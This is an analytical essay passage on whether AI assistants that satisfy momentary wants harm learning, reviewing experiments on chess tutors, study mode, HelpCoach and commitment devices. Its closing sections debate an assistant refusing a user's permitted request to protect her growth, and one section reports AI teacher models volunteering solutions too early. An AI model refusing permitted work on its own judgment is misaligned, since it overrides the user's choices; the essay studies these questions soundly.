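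The players' answers make them look like Laibson's sophisticates, who foresee their own weakness. But at least some of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews after the training, and a player who realised in week 12 that she had relied on the button may not have known it in week 3. Present bias explains why someone who wants to improve might click anyway, but a constant bias should produce a fairly constant number of clicks. The number more than doubled, so using the button seems to have made players want it more.

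### Lost struggle and lost accomplishment

Poulidis and his co-authors offer two explanations for the size of the loss. One is that the button spared players the effort of searching for a move, which is how they would have learned. Asking for help reduced learning in positions that were difficult for a player but within reach, which the researchers call the zone of proximal development. It made little difference in very easy positions, where the player would have found the move anyway, or in hopelessly hard ones, where she would probably have learned little by searching.

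Players chose where to click, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the two groups. If it is right, an assistant could answer many questions freely and still protect growth, as long as it held back on problems the learner was close to solving.

The other explanation is that the button made training less rewarding. Players who had it completed 24% fewer games, and many said clicking it reduced their sense of accomplishment. Playing fewer games probably accounts for only part of the difference in learning. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, 24% fewer games would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%, but the actual gain was 30%.

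The button reduced learning less for more motivated players, but even they learned less with it than without it. In INSEAD Knowledge, Poulidis identifies these players as those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, whereas Knowledge at Wharton describes them as those who played for enjoyment rather than outside rewards. Advanced players came to over-rely on the button just as beginners did. The strength of a desire to improve therefore makes a difference, as the second claim of the defence requires, but in this experiment a strong desire did not prevent the loss of learning.

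### Two ways of serving the same players

The two versions of the tutor correspond roughly to two ways of satisfying preferences: the one with the button served players' momentary wants, and the one without it served the aim that had brought them to a chess club. The experiment counts against the defence if a preference-satisfying AI would behave like the tutor with the button, because keen learners made less than half the progress they could have made, but supports it if the AI would behave like the other tutor, because those players improved as they had wanted to. The fourth claim therefore depends on the first and third, since the AI must give the learner's aim priority and be able to recognise it.

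The researchers assigned the groups, though, so no player chose the version that worked better. When players said they wanted training with no tips, they were answering a hypothetical question. That training would also have differed from the better version, since it would presumably have removed the useful alerts along with the button.

Both groups had AI help, so the main comparison cannot show whether AI help is better than none. Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than players outside the study who had no access to the platform, but those players may have differed in other ways, such as how much they practised. The button also differed from the alerts in both who controlled it and what it revealed. A button that offered a hint might have done much less damage than one that revealed the move.

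Players can also misuse help that comes after a game, when it can't replace their own effort. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform who could ask an AI to analyse games they had already played. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), which reports the same study, identifies the platform as lichess.org, where this feedback is free. Players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success than after a failure, but they played worse after feedback on successes and better after feedback on failures. The study was not a randomised experiment, but it suggests that learners who choose what to get help with may choose the wrong things.

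*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows how an extra option can make someone worse off when self-control takes effort. Economists ordinarily assume this cannot happen, because she can ignore the option. In the paper's model, a researcher chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a longer one with a larger, later reward. AI helps her succeed with little skill but prevents her from learning by doing. If immediate rewards tempt her, the AI can lower her welfare even if she never uses it, because resisting it takes effort. It can also push her towards the short project. In some cases, though, AI leads people in the model to acquire more skill.

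### Giving up sooner when the AI is gone

On-demand help may also affect how long people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants practised on 12 fraction problems in the first experiment, 11 in the second, and five reading-comprehension questions in the third. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the answer by typing "answer?".

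Liu and colleagues then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem, but wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI help | Solved alone: no AI | Skipped: after AI help | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
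| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

The second experiment is better evidence than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, but weak participants with the AI could copy answers and stay in. Exclusions removed 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI, and the two groups lost similar shares. The effect on solving problems was 0.19 standard deviations, down from 0.42 in the first experiment.

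A commenter on Glessmer's post raises a different doubt about these results. Participants earned about $3 however they performed, so they had a good reason to finish quickly and little reason to think, especially after the researchers had encouraged them to use a tool and then taken it away. Pay alone cannot explain the difference, because the control group earned the same. But it does limit what the experiments can tell us about the defence, because someone who does fractions for $3 may not want to get better at them, whereas the chess players had joined a club, which suggests they wanted to improve.

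Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Unaided work then feels harder than it used to, and each request makes the next one more attractive. This would fit the rise in requests among the chess players. They also suggest that people who seldom work alone never find out what they can do, and so give up on problems they could have solved. Both explanations are conjectures.

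### Asking for a hint and asking for the solution

A learner given a hint still has to do some of the reasoning, whereas she can simply read or copy a solution. Similarly, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) concludes from earlier research that learning with AI depends partly on how the user and the assistant divide the reasoning.

At the end of their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people in the AI group how they had used the AI. Of these, 61% had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% had not used it. When they worked alone, those who had asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and those who had not used the AI solved 89%. The control group solved 77%.

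The groups may have differed from the start, so these figures are not conclusive evidence that hints are harmless and solutions harmful. The people who ignored the AI had done much the same practice as the control group, yet they solved 12 percentage points more. Using the AI cannot have caused that difference. More likely, abler or keener people chose to do without it. By the same reasoning, the hint-seekers may already have been keener than the answer-seekers. All the groups had similar pretest scores, but a pretest of three easy problems could miss such a difference. Liu and colleagues say that the pattern is not necessarily causal.

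In an experiment close to the programming student's case, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied professional software engineers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Screen recordings linked the losses to delegating the work, and engineers who engaged with the material tended to keep their learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives the same warning about this link, because the engineers chose how to use the assistant and the better learners may have chosen the better method.

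To separate the effect of hints from the character of the people who ask for them, researchers have to decide who gets hints, as they did in an experiment in high-school mathematics. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students with an ordinary GPT chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower on an exam taken without the chatbot. Other students used a guided version, which gave teacher-designed hints in place of direct solutions, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). They scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and about the same on the exam.

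This is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, because the students did not choose which of the two groups they were in. It is less encouraging about hints as a way to grow, since the guided students did far better during practice than students with no AI but had no visible advantage in the exam.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people requested more help from a simulated AI assistant when requests cost less. Those who requested help did worse after the researchers removed it. A chess player could reveal a move with one click, though doing so was a little embarrassing.

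### Assistants that step in too early

A student who would have been content with a hint may get the solution anyway. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain et al., 2026), one AI model played a student and four others took turns as its teacher. The student reasoned through 1,500 problems in code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The teacher saw this reasoning 50 characters at a time, and after each piece it could either wait or send its one message for that problem.

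The teacher models stepped in on 90% of the problems, after seeing an average of only 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved without help.

Teo and colleagues also had 25 people recruited online act as the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. These people stepped in less often and much later than the models did, and they revealed less of the answer.

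| On the same 30 brain teasers | AI teachers | Human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 94% | 74% |
| Share of the reasoning seen before stepping in | 24% | 74% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 14% | 5% |
| Messages that came close to the solution | 45% | 30% |

The models stepped in too often partly because they could not tell when the student was going to succeed. When the researchers showed them the whole attempt and told them whether the answer was right, the models stepped in on 54% of the problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. A real tutor has to decide without that information, and people managed to wait without it. Instructing the models to step in only if truly necessary changed little.

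The help often fixed the problem at hand, but it did not make the simulated student reliably better at a related problem afterwards. This is weak evidence about human learning, because the student was a language model that could still see the earlier exchange and could not get bored, discouraged or curious. The behaviour of the assistants acting as teachers is more informative. They volunteered much of the answer before the student had got far, whereas the chess players had to press a button to see it.

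### Experiments in which AI help raised unaided scores

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. In one, unrestricted access worked better than a restriction the researchers had expected to help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students in Berlin study a textbook excerpt on economics for 25 minutes before a multiple-choice test. One group had only the text, another also had an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes with only the text. All the students took the test without the tutor or the text, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

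Students with free access scored 0.34 standard deviations above the group with only the text. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the average student with free access did better than about 63% of the text-only group. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 standard deviations above the text-only group, which could have been chance. The difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so it is weak evidence that having to wait did harm. It is better evidence that free access did not do the damage Fischer and colleagues had predicted.

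The session records suggest why. Students with free access still did their own reading. They read for nearly six minutes on average before their first question, then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait asked a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues think free access let students clear up confusion when it arose, while the delay left the others with a backlog of questions.

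The students' own opinions would have been a poor guide for an assistant. When the researchers asked how long someone should read before turning to the tutor, students in the text-only group said 17 minutes on average, and the other groups said about 15 and a half. An assistant that enforced these waits would have made students wait longer than the restricted group did. The restricted group enjoyed their preparation more than the text-only group, although they did not score significantly higher.

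As in the chess experiment, the results differed between learners. Access to the tutor raised the scores of students who cared little about avoiding boredom by 0.50 standard deviations, but did almost nothing for those who cared more. Students who seldom procrastinated also gained, while the gain for procrastinators was not statistically significant. Fischer and colleagues call these comparisons only suggestive, because the groups were small. If the differences are real, an AI tutor is least helpful to people whose momentary wants most often interfere with their learning.

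Contractor and Reyes ran a longer test with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Some students, chosen at random, could use any AI tool, and the rest could use none. About two-thirds of those allowed to use AI did so.

On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their essays were hardly better than the others' while they had AI, but when everyone wrote a second essay without it a week later, theirs were clearer and more relevant to the question.

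These students had an ordinary chatbot with no instructions to limit its help. Of the students who used it, Contractor and Reyes classify about half as "augmentation" users, who mostly asked it to explain things, and about a third as "automation" users, who had it draft their essays. The augmentation users kept their gains on the test, while the improvement in the automation users' essays disappeared when they no longer had the AI. Since the students chose how to use the AI, this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hint-seekers and answer-seekers.

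### Which work the AI took over

Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect of AI on learning was positive, at 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, as in the high-school mathematics experiment, and gains often came from settings where it acted as a coach, such as classroom practice with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance.

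Their own experiment seems to fit this pattern even though the AI could write the whole essay, because the test measured knowledge of the topic, and writing was only one way of learning it. Students with access to AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. The AI took over some of the writing, which the test did not measure, and so left students more time to learn about the topic. In the chess experiment, finding the move was both the task and the skill, so every revealed move replaced some practice.

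The students in Berlin and Middlebury also had less to gain from a shortcut. In Berlin they could not end the study period early, so asking the tutor for a summary would not have got them home sooner. In Middlebury they could not end the session before 50 minutes had passed. In both places, the first test came soon after they had studied, and they could earn money for doing well. Someone with strong present bias will still study if the reward is half an hour away and there is nothing better to do until then. The programming student's exam, however, is months off, and she can go to bed as soon as she has the code.

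The studies may also have found different results because they covered different lengths of time. Neither trial followed students for more than about a week, while the chess players' reliance grew over three months. *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch* reports an experiment in which students studied a topic with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* says that those who had used ChatGPT without restriction scored 11 percentage points lower.

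The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes a much larger study over a longer period. Six months after students first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Entrance-exam scores fell by 18–24%, though the full decline took about two years to appear. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the results depend on students' own reports of when they started and on the assumption that users and non-users would otherwise have developed alike. Even so, the gap between homework and exam scores suggests that the work people hand in can be a misleading measure of their growth.

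A learner who acts on a desire to improve can therefore grow with AI, sometimes more than without it. For the programming student, an assistant could safely take over the parts of an assignment that she isn't trying to learn, such as installing the software or formatting the report. It could also explain an error message she would never have understood alone. But the assistant could not safely find the bug for her, because finding it is what she enrolled to learn. She might find it herself by one in the morning, but at eleven o'clock it is the part she most wants to hand over.

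## Choosing limits in advance, from savings accounts to learning modes

The programming student may be quite sure at breakfast that she wants to find her own bugs, but at eleven at night she wants the finished code. In the morning, she could use a commitment device to limit what she does that evening. She might ask a friend to change her password until midnight, or promise to pay him £50 if she hands in code she did not write.

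An AI assistant could easily offer commitment devices. If a user told it in the morning to withhold code and then asked for code later that day, an assistant that refused would be following her earlier instruction rather than guessing which of her wants was the lasting one. This helps the self-improvement defence only if enough people accept such limits and the limits hold once people want to escape them.

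### What it is worth to be bound

In the earlier example of present bias, the student has a beta of 0.7. The day before, she values an evening of study at 1.4 and the AI system's answer at 0.7. If she foresees that she will take the answer, being bound to study is worth 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7 to her, so she would give up anything less than 0.7 today to be bound. If the loss came later instead, she would accept a loss of up to 1, because she multiplies later losses by 0.7 too.

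A student who does not foresee the lapse expects to study either way. She values the evening at 1.4 with or without the limit, so she places no value on the limit, although she needs it just as much. Many people are probably somewhere in between. A student who thinks she has a 40% chance of giving in would value the limit at 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which may be less than the effort of setting it up.

Someone who declines a commitment device may not want to study, or she may want to study but be too confident that she will. An assistant that treated her refusal as proof that she doesn't want to study would misread many of the people who most need help.

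### Withholding answers and getting someone to study

The calculation assumes a limit that makes her study. A limit that only stops the assistant from giving finished code is weaker, because she can go to bed instead of studying. The table shows what three students would do, and how much they would value each limit the day before if they foresaw their own behaviour.

| Beta | With finished code available | With finished code blocked | Worth of the block | Worth of being bound to study |
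|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Takes the code | Does neither | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 | 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7 |
| 0.8 | Takes the code | Studies | 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 | 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 |
| 0.9 | Studies | Studies | 0 | 0 |

The block is ideal for the student with a beta of 0.8, who would study if the assistant did not exist, but it makes things worse for the student with a beta of 0.7, who would lose the code and still not study. If she understood herself, she would refuse the block even if it were free.

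An assistant can make studying easier as well as block the code. Suppose good hints reduce the effort of an evening's work from 6 to 5 without reducing how much the student learns. On the night, studying is then worth 0.7 × 8 − 5 = 0.6 to the student with a beta of 0.7, which is better than doing nothing but worse than the code, which is worth 1. She would study if the assistant gave hints and blocked the code, but not if it did only one of these.

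### Leaving a way out

Even people who foresee their own weakness have a reason to refuse a strict limit, which is that something may go wrong. Suppose that on some evenings the student has a fever, and studying would take 20 units of effort. Being bound to study on such an evening is worth 0.7 × (8 − 20) = −8.4 to her the day before. If the chance of a fever is f, she prefers the strict limit to no limit only if

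1.4(1 − f) − 8.4f > 0.7

which means that f must be below 1 in 14.

She would accept a limit much more readily if she could escape it by taking a penalty. Escaping would gain her 1.4 on an ordinary evening (the code at 1 minus studying at −0.4) and 15.4 on the evening of the fever. If the penalty at the time is between those two figures, she will therefore keep to the limit when she is merely tempted and escape it when she is ill. With a penalty of 2, she would accept the limit as long as she expected a fever on fewer than one evening in three.

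So the best limit for her is one she can override, but only with some difficulty. The right level of difficulty differs between people, and a designer who set the same level for everybody would trap some users and fail to restrain others.

### Savings, cigarettes and phones

Economists have run field experiments to see how many people accept commitment devices. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered randomly chosen customers an account locked until a date or balance they had picked. The account paid no extra interest, so a customer who trusted herself to save had no financial reason to want it. Most customers declined, but average savings among those offered the account still rose relative to savings among those who were not.

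Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a harsher contract. Smokers who accepted paid their own money into an account and lost it if they later failed a urine test for nicotine. An even smaller share of people accepted this offer, but smokers who were offered the contract were somewhat more likely to quit than those who were not.

Limits that are easy to set are more popular. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) gave smartphone users a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Many used it, and the group with the tool spent less time on average on social media and similar apps than the group without it.

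In each case, the average effect on everyone who receives an offer combines how many people accept it with how well it works for them. If a limit affects only those who accept it,

average effect = share who accept × effect on those who accept

Suppose a quarter of a class accepts a limit, and half of those students study on an evening when they would otherwise have taken the code. The share of the class that studies then rises by 12.5 percentage points. A company that looked only at the students who accepted the limit would correctly conclude that it works very well for them. But the defence is about people in general, and the limit would change nothing for the other three-quarters of the class.

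As with the learners who asked for hints, people who accept a limit may already be more determined than those who decline it, so a company cannot measure the limit's effect simply by comparing the two groups.

A person can also arrange in advance to get reminders and encouragement, which don't restrict her choices. Mirjam Stieger and colleagues (2021) tested a smartphone coach on people who had chosen a personality trait they wanted to change. Those who were coached reported more change in the direction they wanted than people on a waiting list, and the changes lasted after the coaching ended. Friends and relatives noticed a change only in people who had wanted to increase a trait, not in those who had wanted to reduce one. Everyone in the trial had volunteered to change, so it is evidence of how well coaching works for people who accept it, but little evidence of how many people would accept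 it.

### A learning mode with an off switch

The nearest thing to such a limit in a widely used AI assistant is a learning mode. OpenAI announced one for ChatGPT in July 2025 (*Introducing study mode*). A user who turns it on gets guiding questions, hints and short quizzes instead of a finished answer. Anthropic and Google introduced similar modes the same year, learning mode in Claude and Guided Learning in Gemini.

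A separate mode is needed because of how standard ChatGPT behaves. According to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces*, even OpenAI's own team agrees that it tends to work as an "answer machine".

OpenAI created study mode by giving its models written instructions along with the user's messages, rather than by retraining them. Teachers and researchers helped write the instructions. Using instructions let the company make changes quickly, but also led to what OpenAI called "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". The company said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

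Study mode is a poor commitment device because leaving it takes almost no effort. The launch post listed the ability to turn it on and off easily during a conversation as a key feature. On a desktop computer today, the student can leave by putting her cursor next to the word "Study" and pressing Backspace. In the example, leaving has to carry a penalty of at least 1.4 for the commitment to hold on an ordinary evening, and one keystroke is a far smaller penalty.

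James Donovan, who leads OpenAI's research on learning, hoped for a feedback loop, described in Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT ‘study mode’ feature aims to encourage critical thinking*, in which students absorb information better, notice that they are learning faster, and so keep using the mode. That would greatly help the defence, because the desire to learn would grow stronger with use. But the physics students described earlier felt that they had learned less from the classes that taught them more, and the chess players pressed their help button more every week even though they knew it was bad for them.

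OpenAI's launch post and help pages do not report how many people use study mode, or how often they switch it off halfway through a problem. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentions "promising gains in student performance" from OpenAI's own early evaluation of tools like study mode, but gives no figures. The public evidence is therefore not enough to estimate study mode's average effect.

### The switch that seemed to disappear

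In May 2026 users noticed that study mode was missing from ChatGPT's ordinary menu. The blog post *Another death in the AI-in-education family* reports that Donovan confirmed the change in a public debate. ChatGPT would instead detect when students were trying to study and withhold the answers automatically. OpenAI's press team then told the blogger that people could still open the mode by typing a slash. The blogger found that this worked on the website but not in the mobile app. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026), a less reliable source, similarly says OpenAI pointed users to two typed commands.

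OpenAI says that users can now switch on study mode on every ChatGPT plan, on the web and on phones, from the menu, by searching, or at its own web address. Automatic detection has not replaced this switch, although OpenAI uses a similar method for teenagers.

A student who presses a switch tells the assistant her aim, so it doesn't have to guess, but the switch does nothing for a student who is sure she won't need it. A detector could help that student too, but it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose that a fifth of all requests for finished code come from learners, and that a detector flags 90% of the learners and 10% of everyone else. Out of 100 requests, it would flag 18 from learners and 8 from other people, so nearly a third of the flagged requests would come from professionals who only wanted to save time. Donovan told Times Higher Education that OpenAI could not rely fully on features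 for detecting cheating because they raised too many false alarms.

When a detector holds a person back, the limit is justified by her assistant's judgment that she would want one, not by a choice she made in advance.

### Study hours

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a setting that comes closer to a commitment device. Its version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17 has study hours, during which new conversations start in study mode. OpenAI says teenagers or their parents can choose these hours. A fifteen-year-old could decide on Sunday that her assistant will ask her questions between seven and ten on school nights. This version also shows reminders that direct teenagers to study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment.

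How firmly the setting holds depends on who controls it. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that teenagers cannot change settings that a linked parent manages. They can unlink their account at any time, but the parent receives a notification, which works much like the penalty for leaving in the example. A teenager with a good reason to unlink can still do so and explain it to her parent afterwards, but the prospect of that conversation may deter one who just wants her homework finished.

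A teenager could get around study hours more easily, however, by asking for answers in an old conversation, because study hours do not apply to conversations that are already open, to projects, or to customised versions of ChatGPT. They are also off until someone schedules them, and they do not block ChatGPT. Some universities and schools go further. OpenAI says that administrators of certain education accounts can require study mode for ordinary conversations, which removes the control for choosing it.

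A parent or an administrator sets most of these firmer limits, which protect the teenager's growth whether or not she wants it protected. They support the defence only when she asked for them or would have. OpenAI describes study hours only for teenagers' accounts, and parental controls end when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older. The programming student, in her first term at university, is probably just too old for either. Unless her university requires study mode, she can turn it on or off herself.

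### A hurdle at the moment of asking

An assistant might also make learners stop and think before it answers. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HelpCoach* with university students learning web programming, whose situation is close to the student's.

They first watched how 44 undergraduates on a programming course used a chatbot. In their view, a good request names both the knowledge the student is missing and the kind of help she wants, such as a hint, a check of her work or a similar example. Fewer than a quarter of the students' questions did both. How specific students thought their questions were was not reliably related to how specific the questions were.

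Even when the researchers' test questions specified the kind of help, the chatbot kept to that kind in only 31% of its replies and added more in the rest. New instructions raised the share that kept to the requested kind to 61%.

HelpCoach is a chat window add-on that gives each question up to three stars for being specific. If a question falls short, a form suggests relevant topics and suitable kinds of help so that the student can rewrite it. The form stops appearing as her questions improve. She can also press a button labelled "Skip guidance this time", and the full list of options includes being told the answer. HelpCoach therefore forbids no requests, but it makes vague ones slightly more trouble than considered ones.

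Jin and colleagues compared 20 students who had HelpCoach with 20 who used the same chatbot without it. Both groups had some training beforehand in how to ask for help. The researchers judged the students' questions as first written, before HelpCoach suggested any changes.

| | With HelpCoach | Without HelpCoach |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions, first task | 57% | 41% |
| Specific questions, second task | 65% | 34% |
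| Gain on a six-question test, same day | 1.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Gain on the same test, a week later | 1.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Specific questions a week later, with HelpCoach removed | 44% | 32% |

The difference in test gains on the same day could have been chance, but a week later it was large and statistically significant. The students with HelpCoach had kept what they learned, while the others had lost most of it.

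The follow-up included only 17 students from the HelpCoach group and 13 from the other. The researchers also left out people who had sent the chatbot fewer than three messages, which may have removed some of the most independent students. As the last row of the table shows, the difference in how students asked questions was no longer statistically significant without HelpCoach, so the habits it encouraged may not last. Questionnaires about how well students regulated their own learning showed no difference between the groups at any point.

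Several students' descriptions of HelpCoach fit the idea of a limit. One said it helped them "keep the boundary of fighting our urges to still learn". Another admitted that with ordinary ChatGPT they would have pasted in all their code and pasted back the response.

Such a small hurdle made a difference even though students could easily skip it, which is encouraging. But they were under little pressure to skip it, because they were in a paid study with no mark at stake and no deadline the next morning. The researchers also decided who got HelpCoach, so the experiment shows how well the hurdle works, not how many students would choose to have it. Some said they would like to use it in future, but that is easy to say, as was the chess players' wish for training with no tips.

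Hurdles can also irritate people who do not need them. In the classroom study, an earlier version interrupted students on every other message, whether or not the question was good. Students who considered themselves self-disciplined found it a nuisance, and others skipped its advice. A learner who can turn a limit off will probably do so once it annoys her, even if she still wants to learn.

### The coach who can be overruled

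Anderson and colleagues would build the choice into the assistant by letting users pick whether it acts as a concierge, collaborator or coach. The provider would explain in plain language what each role changes, including when the assistant will disagree. When the coach pushes back, it would give a short reason based on the user's stated goals or on the evidence.

They want the coach to behave differently over a whole conversation, not just sound sterner. It would look for patterns, such as growing dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions, then point them out and ask whether the user would like a different mode. It would start with a nudge and challenge the user only if that seemed necessary. It might tell the student that this was the fourth night in a row she had asked for a complete solution, and remind her what she had said in September.

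Anderson and colleagues argue that if developers have trained a model to win approval within a conversation, that training will keep undermining the design of a mode like this. They are replying to people who think a well-designed product on top of an ordinary model is enough. OpenAI's trouble with inconsistent behaviour in study mode is what their argument would predict, but it does not prove them right, because instructions can fail for other reasons.

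Training an AI coach properly requires measuring whether it helped. The easiest option is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, then check that those features lead to better outcomes. A harder option is to build a model that predicts the outcome from part of a conversation. The hardest is to follow up with people and train on whole conversations that ended well or badly. Outcomes would be fairly easy to measure for a programming student, who could take a short test without the assistant, but much harder for someone who had asked for advice about a marriage.

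The proposal may not cover the student's request, because Anderson and colleagues think immediate preferences remain a reasonable target for coding. That is true for a professional who wants to save an hour. But when a student asks for code, she is also deciding what kind of programmer to become, so sorting requests by subject would wrongly treat her request like the professional's.

The greater difficulty is that the user can overrule the coach, change her goal or switch it to another role whenever she likes. Anderson and colleagues insist on this because they want to avoid paternalism, and they admit that even an optional mode can steer people through its defaults and labels. But a coach that she can turn into a concierge at will has the same weakness as study mode, because she can set aside its good advice for whatever she wants at the moment.

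A provider could keep the override but delay it, so that a change of role takes effect the next day. The student who asks for a concierge at eleven is then choosing for tomorrow night. A day ahead, she values studying at 1.4 and taking the answer at 0.7, so she has no reason to ask. If she has lost interest in programming, she will ask anyway and get her concierge in the morning. The delay therefore distinguishes a change of mind from a bad evening better than her words at the time could. It would serve her badly on the night of the fever, so she would also need a way to switch immediately in an emergency, with some penalty for using it.

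### One tab away

All of these limits apply to one assistant, and the student can open another in a few seconds. Her exit then costs only the trouble of opening a new tab, pasting in her code, and perhaps feeling that she has let herself down. Call this cost c. If c is no more than 1, she will study when her beta is above

(7 − c) / 8

If c is 0, she studies only if her beta is above 0.875. The threshold falls to 0.85 if c is 0.2, and to 0.8 if c is 0.6. Raising c above 1 keeps her from taking the code, but a student whose beta is below 0.75 would then do nothing instead. A small nuisance therefore changes the behaviour of people who were already close to studying. Economists' estimates of beta mostly lie between 0.5 and 0.8, so there may be few such people, but the numbers in the example are invented and a more interesting assignment would change them.

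A limit on every assistant would work better. She could install software that blocks them all on her laptop after ten, much as the phone users limited their apps, but she would lose the useful explanations along with the finished code.

A better assistant might also make the other tab less attractive by offering hints that make studying easier. With a beta of 0.7, she will choose studying over free finished code if the hints bring the effort of studying below 4.6, since 0.7 × 8 − 4.6 = 1. The hints must do this without reducing what she learns. Explaining an error message could work, but finding the bug for her would lower the benefit along with the effort.

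The smokers' contract suggests another approach. It relied on urine tests, which would show nicotine wherever the smokers had bought their cigarettes. The locked savings account was easier to get around, because customers could still spend whatever money they kept elsewhere.

Similarly, the student could stake something on what she can do rather than on which tools she uses. In September she might put down a deposit that she loses if she fails a short programming test, taken each Friday without AI. She would discount this later loss, so it would have to be worth more than 2 to her to outweigh the 1.4 she gains tonight by taking the code. Her assistant could set the tests and leave her free to use any tool during the week. If she copied the answer from another tab on Thursday night, she would still have to find the next bug herself on Friday.

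## Whether an assistant that refuses a request still serves preferences

If there is a test on Friday, the student's assistant can give her whatever she asks for during the week. Without a test, it must sometimes withhold what she asks for to protect her growth, and this creates a dilemma for the defence. If the assistant weighs her desires by their strength at the time, her desire for the finished code will often win, as it did the night before the deadline when an assistant simply added strengths. If it sides with her desire to improve, it needs a justification. The justification can't be that learning is better for people than resting, because the assistant would then be promoting its designers' view of a good life instead of serving her preferences.

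Refusing a request can serve a person's preferences when the request rests on a false belief. A waiter who knows that a customer is allergic to nuts will not bring her the walnut cake she pointed at, because she wants it only while she believes it is safe. The student has no such false belief. She knows that the code will earn her a mark and teach her very little, and she wants it anyway. A defender who still thinks that a refusal serves her preferences must appeal to something she agreed to earlier, will approve of later, or would choose if she were thinking clearly.

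### What she agreed to beforehand

Suppose a user told her assistant on Sunday not to give her finished code that week, even if she asked for it. If the assistant refuses her request on Tuesday, it is following her instruction, and the refusal can be justified without a theory of the good life. But if she has only said that she wants to be able to program, she has not authorised the assistant to refuse, just as a man who tells his friends that he wants to lose weight has not authorised them to take away his plate.

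Even if a user explicitly told the assistant on Sunday to refuse a certain request, someone has to explain why that instruction should outrank the request when the user makes it on Tuesday. People can usually withdraw consent. If a patient signs a consent form but changes her mind on the morning of the operation, the surgeon may not go ahead. Anyone who wants a commitment device has to give up some of this freedom by saying in advance that later pleas won't count. Odysseus did this when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release.

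His order had authority because it covered the exact request he later made. The student's instruction has similar authority if she said, "When I ask for code the night before a deadline, give me a hint." It has much less if she has a fever that night and wasn't thinking of illness when she gave the instruction.

### What she will approve of afterwards

An assistant could justify a refusal by predicting that the user will be grateful later, as parents often do with children, but its own conduct may produce that gratitude. Suppose it refuses to write a student's code all term, and she works through her bugs, comes to enjoy programming, and is grateful in June. Suppose instead that it supplies the code, and she scrapes through the course, switches to history, and is grateful for that. In this example, she later approves of whichever policy the assistant followed.

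An assistant that aimed at a user's later approval would also have the incentive Russell warns against, which is to make her easy to please.

Later approval is better evidence over short periods, when she has had little time to change. The assistant could hold back the code for an hour and ask her at breakfast whether she was glad it did. If she said yes on nine mornings out of ten, it would have a fair idea of what she would say about the next evening. She would have to agree to the first few trials, though, or the assistant would be experimenting on her without her consent.

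### "As judged by themselves"

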